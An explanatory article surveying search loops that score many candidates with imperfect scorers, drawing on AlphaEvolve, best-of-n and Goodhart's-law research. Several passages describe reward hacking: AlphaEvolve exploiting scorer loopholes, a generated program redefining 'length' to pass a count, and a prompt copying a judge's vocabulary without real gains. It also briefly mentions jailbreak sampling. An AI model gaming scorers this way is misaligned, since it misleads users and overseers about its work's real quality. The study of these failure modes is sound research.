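# Scaling search against an imperfect scorer: when more candidates help and when they stop helping

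## What is a search loop, and what does it mean to exploit its scorer?

A search loop generates many possible answers to a problem, scores each one automatically and keeps the best. Engineers use such loops to choose among several chatbot replies, write programs that pass a set of tests, look for new mathematical constructions, and design molecules or robot movements. A language model that solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred will almost certainly solve it at least once in a thousand attempts, and if a computer can recognise a correct solution, nobody has to read the failed attempts. But when the scoring is imperfect, the loop also selects for errors that raise a candidate's score.

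The *generator* proposes *candidates*, each of which is an answer, program, design or action. It is usually a language model, but it can also be a random mutation rule or a numerical optimiser. The *scorer* is an automatic procedure that gives each candidate a number or a pass/fail verdict. A scorer whose verdict decides whether a candidate is acceptable at all, such as a proof checker, is usually called a *verifier*. A *selection rule* uses the scores to choose a candidate, most often the one with the highest score. Loops that run for many rounds also need an *archive*, which stores earlier candidates and their scores so that later rounds can build on them.

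### One round of best-of-n

The simplest loop has no archive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it in five steps: choose a number n, draw n candidates independently from the generator, score each one, find the one with the highest score, and return it. Because the draws are independent, the amount of search is n.

Researchers often restate that amount as a KL divergence, which measures how far the returned outputs have moved from the generator's ordinary outputs, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For best-of-n the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this bound on its horizontal axes. The bound is zero for a single draw, about 6 nats for a thousand draws and about 10 for sixty thousand. This slow growth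 reflects a limit of best-of-n, which can only return outputs that the generator produces. Best-of-n can therefore exploit a scoring error only if one of the candidates triggers it. If one candidate in ten thousand triggers an error, a user who draws ten will probably never encounter it, but a user who draws a hundred thousand almost certainly will.

### One round of an evolutionary program search

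In an evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites high-scoring earlier programs and the loop scores the results. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which was built at Google DeepMind and applied to open mathematical problems and Google's own computing infrastructure. The user supplies a starting program, which may be crude, and a scoring function. If the user wants to find large graphs with a certain property, for instance, the scoring function runs the candidate program, checks that the graph it produces has the property, and returns the graph's size.

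1. The controller draws a parent program from the archive, along with a few other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change.
3. The language model replies with a list of edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edits to the parent, which yields a child program.
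5. The scorer runs the child. Users can arrange the tests in a cascade, so that only programs that do well on the easy ones go on to the expensive ones.
6. The controller stores the child and its scores in the archive.

AlphaEvolve's archive keeps a variety of programs, because a loop that always rewrote its current best program would soon produce only small variations on it. The archive combines two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each of several types and one that maintains partly separate populations. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied four other systems and defined evolutionary coding agents by much the same parts.

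The candidates in this loop depend on one another, so an error in scoring one program can pass into the prompts from which the model writes later programs. Counting programs also understates the amount of search. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), most candidates were themselves search programs, each with a fixed time limit of, say, 100 seconds, and each was scored on the best object it found in that time. A single call to the language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of constructions, all scored by the same function.

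Google now offers the loop as a cloud service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the archive and the prompt sampler as the components the service provides. The hard part is still writing a scorer that measures what the user intends.

### Four kinds of scorer

An *exact certificate* is a result that a computer can check completely. For example, a computer can check whether a recipe for multiplying matrices gives the correct product. Novikov and colleagues rounded every entry of a proposed recipe to a whole or half number before checking it, so that a recipe with small numerical errors could not pass. A formal proof in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step, is even stricter. Errors can still arise outside the check, because the user may have certified the wrong statement or the surrounding code may rely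 on something it should not. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported a program that had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length" for it. Counting can be checked exactly, but not if the scorer relies on the candidate's own code for the count.

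A *test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. It checks only part of what the specification requires, so a wrong program can pass, and one that does is called a *false positive*.

A *simulator* replaces a physical or mathematical system with a simplified calculation, which is usually accurate for the cases its builders had in mind and less accurate elsewhere. Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem when they needed a function to be positive everywhere but the scoring code tested it only at separate points. A function could pass that test and still be negative between the points, and they list this kind of gap among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

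The loosest of the four is a *learned model*, which predicts a score from examples. It is commonly a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. For example, Gao and colleagues explain that the model may keep favouring longer answers well past the point where length helps if longer answers were always better in the training data. A judge, which is a language model that grades against written instructions, has similar weaknesses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

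In practice users mix these. AlphaEvolve can add a language model's rating of qualities such as a program's simplicity to an otherwise exact score. When that rating decides between candidates, the combined score is only as reliable as the rating.

### Proxy score, true quality and the turning point

Suppose a programmer wants a function that removes repeated entries from a list and leaves the rest in their original order. She has a language model write n versions, runs each on a fixed set of test lists, and keeps the fastest one that passes. The speed of a passing version is its *proxy score*, the value the scorer assigns as a stand-in for what she wants. *True quality* is what she wants, a fast function that works on the lists her users will give it.

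Her test lists are in ascending order, so repeated entries stand side by side. A version that compares each entry only with its neighbour therefore passes every test. It also runs faster than a correct version, because it keeps no record of earlier entries. But given the list 3, 1, 3, it removes nothing. When the loop returns this version, the loop has *exploited* the scorer, meaning it has gained proxy score through a flaw without a matching gain in true quality. (The literature mostly calls this *reward hacking*.) This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, and without the language model representing the gap in the tests, because selection for speed is enough to favour the faulty version.

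A little arithmetic shows what more search does. Say that half of the model's versions fail the tests, 49% are correct and 1% are neighbour-comparers. The programmer ends up with a correct function if her n draws include no neighbour-comparer and at least one correct version, which has probability

0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

With one draw that is 49%. It rises to about 93% at six draws, then falls to 37% at a hundred and under 1% at five hundred. The expected proxy score never falls as n grows. Six draws is the *turning point*, the amount of search at which true quality peaks. Search beyond that point is *overoptimization*, where more search raises the proxy score but lowers true quality.

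If the neighbour-comparers instead ran slower than every correct version, the tests would still be flawed, but selection would no longer favour the neighbour-comparers. The chance of a correct result would be 1 − 0.51ⁿ, which only rises with n. A defective scorer therefore causes a decline only if its defect lifts bad candidates above good ones. Wahi makes the same point with a scorer that adds a constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true scores.

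Khalaf and colleagues prove more generally that, as search grows, expected true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their result holds under conditions that cover best-of-n, with the random proxy scores rescaled to a uniform distribution. Quality can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline steadily, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the "hacking threshold".

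Researchers use the term "reward hacking" differently. Khalaf and colleagues reserve it for the decline itself, while Bäuerle and colleagues apply it to any high score that brings no useful progress towards the goal. The difference matters in Wahi's example of the judge, which shows exploitation without any measured overoptimization because the score rose while precision stayed the same.

True quality is also somewhat idealised, so experimenters substitute a stricter or independent measurement, such as expert review or tests that someone else wrote. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as their "gold" standard for judging smaller ones. This made thousands of measurements practical but did not account for any difference between the large model's scores and people's judgments.

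### Three reasons for a flat curve

Bäuerle and colleagues report that most AlphaEvolve runs show quick early gains followed by ever smaller ones. True quality can level off like this for three different reasons, which have different remedies.

The generator may have stopped producing new kinds of candidates. In the programmer's case, the thousandth version would use one of the same three methods with different variable names. The scorer is working properly, but the new candidates are no better than the earlier ones.

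Chance may inflate the score. If she times each version only once, how busy her machine is at that moment shifts the result by a few per cent, and the winner among a thousand equally good versions is the one that ran when the machine was idle. A small test set has the same effect, since some programs will suit those tests by luck. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

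Or the score may be inflated by a flaw that the search has found, as with the neighbour-comparers.

The score chart alone seldom shows which of these is at work, but two further measurements usually do. One is a *held-out check*, which uses data or tests that the search never used for selection. The other is to repeat the scoring with a better scorer.

| Cause | Best proxy score as search grows | Winner on fresh data of the same kind | Winner under a better scorer |
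|---|---|---|---|
| No new ideas | Flat | Holds | Holds |
| Chance | Creeps upward | Falls back | Falls back |
| A flaw | Rises while the search finds better exploits | Holds if the fresh data share the flaw | Falls |

People often get the third row wrong. If the programmer creates a second batch of test lists the same way as the first, those lists will also be in ascending order, and the neighbour-comparer will pass them all. Fresh tests remove the effect of luck, but they expose a flaw only if they differ from the old tests in the relevant way, here by including unsorted lists. Pelleriti and colleagues could run a held-out check on contest programs because the contest organiser keeps a private test set. Programs that lose their advantage on the private tests have fitted the public tests too closely, but we can't tell from that result alone whether the cause was bad luck or a systematic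 gap in the public tests.

If a score holds up under both measurements, the search may have stopped improving because it already has the best possible answer, or because the generator is too weak to find a better one. Changing the generator while leaving the scorer alone can help to tell which. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did markedly better after they told it that a construction of a certain size existed, so the first run had evidently stopped short because it lacked an idea. They would have learned much less if the second run had also stalled, because either explanation would still have been possible. The causes can also occur together. For example, a run may exploit a flaw early and spend the rest of its budget on lucky timings of the same exploit.

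### Goodhart's law

Inflated scores are an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four forms. In the *regressional* form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as with the lucky timing. In the *extremal* form, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the *causal* form, someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and in the *adversarial* form, another agent with different goals breaks it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application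 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Which applies depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. A generator that no longer produces new ideas fits neither scheme, because its scores may still be accurate.

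## How far does more search help when the scorer is exact?

If a verifier accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one, more search cannot make the result worse, because the search keeps the first correct candidate it finds. The only uncertainty is how many attempts the generator needs to produce one. Best-of-n with a flawed scorer can at most match best-of-n with a perfect one, so the perfect case is a baseline for judging flawed scorers.

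### Coverage

Suppose a generator solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently has a probability p = 1% of being correct, coverage is 63% after a hundred attempts. For any small p, raising coverage from 5% to 95% takes about sixty times as many attempts, which is a fairly abrupt change when budgets range from one attempt to ten thousand.

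Averages over many tasks rise more gradually. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 candidates per problem on four benchmarks of mathematics and programming, and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. They estimated coverage at every k from one batch by counting the correct candidates and calculating how often k candidates picked at random would include at least one. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Average coverage c roughly followed the curve c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ), where a and b are negative constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. The fit was noticeably worse for formal proofs.

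Coverage rises slowly because the tasks vary in difficulty. For a hypothetical benchmark in five equal parts, whose tasks have success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, the formula gives an average coverage of 15% after ten attempts, 35% after a hundred, 55% after a thousand and 75% after ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly one more part, so the average rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis even though each task follows the abrupt curve.

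Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, for large k, the negative logarithm of average coverage falls as k⁻ᵇ, with b now positive, if the density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1). A benchmark with a larger share of very hard tasks has a smaller b, and its coverage rises more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against Brown and colleagues' data and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. They also explained an exception from work on jailbreaking, where each attempt tries to get a model to answer a harmful request. Every prompt eventually worked on Llama 3 8B, so there was no tail of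 very hard cases, and average success rose faster than a power law.

The slope of such a curve therefore depends partly on the benchmark, and someone with a single problem to solve cannot use it to estimate their own chances. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

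When p is small but not zero, many cheap attempts can beat one expensive attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With the same amount of computation, the smaller of two Llama 3 models had higher coverage on three benchmarks, but the larger one almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

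### Finding the correct candidate

Coverage is useful only if the loop can identify which candidate is correct. On the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at a hundred candidates to 98.4% at ten thousand. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose answers without the answer key, using a majority vote, a reward model's scores, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand candidates, and the reward model evidently did not reliably score such answers above the wrong ones.

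The answer key is imperfect too, because it checks only the final answer, which a model can guess. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind accepted answers to grade-school problems and judged 96 of them sound. But only 15 of the 105 came from problems that the model nearly always failed, and three of those 15 matched a wrong answer in the key. The larger Llama model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counted as one it could not solve. Some coverage at very large k probably comes from lucky guesses, especially for weak models such as the tiny Pythia-160M, which went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The programming results rely on test suites, so they may include false positives.

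### What exact scoring has made possible

Mathematical constructions with exact certificates avoid most of these problems, and checking them often takes far less computation than finding them. A cap set, for example, is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line (lines wrap around at the edges). Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can check a set of 500 points by looking up about 125,000 third points, which takes a fraction of a second. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, which found cap sets that improved on the best known. FunSearch evolved short functions and needed millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files and typically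 needs thousands.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications of entries. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method recursively reduces the 4×4 case to 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes 49 as the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found a procedure with 48. To verify it, a computer expands the 48 products and compares 4,096 coefficients with their required values. Other researchers can build on the procedure without trusting the search that produced it. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers and kept the count at 48.

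Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best-known construction in most cases and improved on it in several, usually after no more than a few hours of preparation. They acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They also report that AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly when small changes to a candidate did not lead smoothly to better scores. On one inequality, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small language model many times. This took about twice as many calls as an expensive model but cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the small model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

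Checking one construction does not establish the general case, so the researchers also needed a proof. In one problem about sets in finite grids, AlphaEvolve produced a general construction, a second system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. Lean can also serve as the verifier from the start. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two proof-writing systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and that two systems have formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. These systems also depend on heavy training, so their results do not measure how much search alone contributes.

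### Width, depth and training during the search

A search can use its budget for width (more candidates per round) or depth (more rounds). In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) systematically varied both, using language models to propose equations to fit data from biology and materials science, with total budgets of up to 128 candidates. Width mattered most. The best setting lay between a single wide round and a single chain of refinements, and it generally became wider as the budget grew. Whether the width came from many parents with few children each or few parents with many mattered much less. The main measure was the fit to the same data that guided the search, so these results show how well the search improved its score, and an equation that fits well may still be wrong.

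The preference for width does not hold for every problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks with many combinations of independent runs and rounds per run. The best combination depended on the task, the method and the total budget. On one task, the method that did worst with a single run did best with forty. Comparing two methods at a single budget can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

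Another use of the budget is to train the generator while the search runs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TTT-Discover. In each of 50 steps, an open-weight language model writes 512 candidates, many of them starting from good earlier ones, and the method uses their scores to update the model's weights. It maximises log E[exp(βR)], where R is the score and a larger β gives the highest scores more weight in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead raise the average score, which is the wrong aim here. A model that always scores 0.9 has a better average than one that usually scores 0.5 and reaches 1.0 once in a thousand attempts, but the second is better for a search with thousands of attempts.

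A TTT-Discover run costs about $500. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, where lower is better, it reached a bound of 0.380876. The previous best AI result was 0.380924, and the best human result was 0.380927. TTT-Discover also produced a GPU program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry, though run time is a noisier score than a mathematical bound.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, question whether the training is necessary. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps only the best program so far. The model writes up to 512 edits of that program, the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well, and the process repeats. In under five hours on eight processors, this packed 26 circles into a unit square with radii summing to 2.635983, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. When they also trained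 the model on the circle problem with a simpler technique, the average score rose but the best score fell. This does not settle whether training helps, because that technique differs from TTT-Discover's, and TTT-Discover still has the better result on the Erdős problem (with a larger model).

All of these comparisons depend on how researchers measure the amount of search. They usually count candidates, but an evolutionary candidate takes more computation than a fresh attempt because its prompt includes earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, measured 600 runs in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. One evolutionary candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. After the researchers gave both approaches equal tokens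 and removed programs that had exploited their scorers, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method.

The other three combinations all involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution beat independent sampling by 23% to 28% on these, apparently because edits to a good arrangement keep improving it for a long time. The comparison somewhat favours independent sampling, because the experiments ended when the evolutionary runs were still improving but sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks.

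### Random sampling and the choice of formulation

*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to evolutionary search. For each of nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper, they asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best one. This random sampling matched AlphaEvolve on two problems and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on eight.

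In the full paper, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem and the same sparse instructions, and they tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive. Random sampling now matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, fewer than before, and AlphaEvolve on two, the same as before. They also tested sequential sampling, in which the prompt includes three earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve on four.

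| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
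| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The table does not show that random sampling could have produced all of AlphaEvolve's results. For the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, the simple methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593, which beat the earlier record by one. But AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger than $20, and it had more expert guidance, so we cannot credit its lead to evolution alone. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

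All four methods tied at 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, which concerns how close to the origin a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. In AlphaEvolve's version of the problem, the search chose three coefficients of a polynomial. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to make the calculation more stable and allowed four more coefficients. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods then reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Search within the old formulation had lowered the published bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Gideoni and colleagues also tested a more restrictive formulation of the packing problem by limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1, and all three methods stopped at 2.514.

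So a search can level off because its formulation contains nothing better than what it has already found, even with a good generator and scorer. Neither a larger budget nor a better search method will help then. Someone has to change what the search is allowed to construct, and these studies left that to people.

The instructions and the starting program also matter. ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a sparse prompt. The same hints made both sampling methods worse, so a prompt tuned for one method can distort a comparison with another. The effect also varies by problem. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting code and hints from their own method, its results were no worse on circle packing but clearly worse on the Erdős problem.

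*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) shows how easily search can get credit for gains that came from its starting program. Sander's system improved ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, for $27.72 in language-model costs, and the keeper of the records accepted the results. But the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything, and the 14 rounds that followed raised the total by about 1%. The same run beat neither the 26-circle nor the 32-circle record.

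## Why is the highest-scoring candidate usually overrated?

With an exact scorer, the highest-scoring candidate is the best one the search has found. When scores contain errors, choosing the highest score favours candidates whose errors happen to raise their scores, as well as good candidates. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the scorer doesn't overrate candidates in general.

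### The winner's curse

The effect is called the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect when an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the recommended option to be worth that much less than its estimate. With ten options the gap is 1.54, and the same calculation gives 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

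The effect doesn't require normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so the winner's overestimate is at least as large. If the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages at least zero.

The curse is strongest when the options are nearly equal. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported an error in its simulation.) A search that has nearly levelled off is close to the worst case, because its latest candidates are often small variations on one another, and their scores differ more because of luck than quality.

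Errors matter less when all candidates share them. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst chooses an overrated option. If both errors always go in the same direction, the chance is only 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average. In the extreme case, the shared error is a constant offset, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

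### A noisy scorer and an exploitable one

How much harm the errors do depends on where they fall. In the two imaginary examples used here to illustrate this, the scorers differ, but the true quality of the generator's honest candidates is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The *noisy scorer* adds an independent error to each candidate's quality, drawn from the same distribution as the quality itself. The *exploitable scorer* gives each honest candidate its true quality as its score, but one draw in 1,000 is an exploit, which outscores every honest candidate and has a true quality of −2.

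Let eₙ be the average of the highest of n standard normal numbers, which is the quality that best-of-n would reach with an exact scorer and no exploits. The noisy scorer's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages √2·eₙ. Quality and error contribute to the score in the same way, so each accounts for half of the winner's score on average, and the winner's true quality is eₙ/√2. With the exploitable scorer, n draws include no exploit with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the winner's expected quality is

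0.999ⁿ·eₙ − 2(1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Draws | Exact scorer: true quality | Noisy scorer: winner's score | Noisy scorer: true quality | Exploitable scorer: chance that an exploit wins | Exploitable scorer: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | nearly 100% | −2.00 |

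With the noisy scorer, the gap between the winner's score and its quality grows from 1.09 at ten draws to 2.29 at a thousand, but quality never falls. A thousand draws with the noisy scorer give about the same quality as 55 with an exact one. If the standard deviation of the error were 3 instead of 1, the winner of a thousand draws would have a true quality of only 1.02, but more draws would still help. With a standard deviation of 1, a user could correct the overestimate by halving every score, which would not change the winner. Smith and Winkler recommend a more general correction, in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions.

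With the exploitable scorer, quality peaks at about 2.09 after roughly eighty draws and then falls sharply. Yet the exploitable scorer does better than the noisy one on the usual measures. If every exploit scores 10, its average absolute error is 0.012, compared with 0.80 for the noisy scorer, and its scores correlate with true quality at 0.93, compared with 0.71. Someone who tested both scorers on a hundred ordinary outputs would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploits, in which case the exploitable scorer would look perfect.

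So where the errors fall matters more than their average size. If the exploitable scorer's large errors instead pushed one good candidate in a thousand to the bottom of the ranking, they would barely affect the search result.

### How far n draws can move the output

Neither scorer changes the generator, which limits how far best-of-n can move the output. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the generator's distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n.

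1. Replace each score with its rank u, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw.
3. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

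Many papers give this formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound when the generator has a finite set of possible outputs. Suppose a generator answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the scorer prefers "yes". Selection can at most return "yes" every time, a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. At a hundred draws the formula gives 3.6 nats, and it keeps growing with more draws. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The error is usually negligible for long texts or programs, but for short answers a graph with the formula on its horizontal axis may greatly overstate the divergence.

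The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the generator. If the generator produces an exploit once in a million draws, a user who takes the best of a thousand will receive it at most once in a thousand uses. This limits how often an exploit appears, but not how much damage it does. At a thousand draws, the bound on KL divergence from the generator is 5.9 nats for both scorers, but the winner's expected quality is 2.29 with the noisy scorer and −0.07 with the exploitable one.

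Wahi gives an upper bound on how much a shift with a divergence of d nats can increase the average overestimate. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, the bound is M√(d/2). The increase can never exceed M anyway, so the bound is informative only when d is below 2, or at most 19 draws for best-of-n.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The noisy scorer stays useful partly because its errors are normally distributed, so very large ones are rare. With other error distributions, more search can eventually bring no benefit.

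A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that eᵗˣ·P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed. The difference affects what a very high score usually means. Suppose a candidate scores 10, and both quality and error are standard normal. A quality of 5 with an error of 5 is then about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10, because two fairly large values are far more probable than one enormous value. If quality is still normal but the density of the error falls as 1/x⁴, a quality of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 with an error of 5, so the high score is almost entirely error.

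Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version for a search that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold, which is similar to best-of-n. Their results assume that the error is independent of quality, along with some technical conditions. If the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, the average quality of accepted candidates returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises, so extreme selection gives about the same quality as no selection. If the tail of the error is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

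Even so, heavy tails alone cannot explain a result like the exploitable scorer's −2. If the error is independent of quality, a better candidate is more likely to win, because it scores higher for any given error. The winner of best-of-n is then, on average, at least as good as a single random draw. If a search ends up below the generator's average, its scorer must therefore tend to overrate bad candidates more than good ones.

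Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that a weaker one is not enough. In their example, quality is standard normal and the scorer is exact for candidates with a quality above 1 or below −1. For candidates in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling candidates, because a large error on one of them is far more common than real quality of that size. However strict the selection, average quality stays finite. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better middling candidates need less luck to reach a high score.)

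Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize KL divergence from the original model to keep the output close to text on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence, even if its true quality is no better than the original model's.

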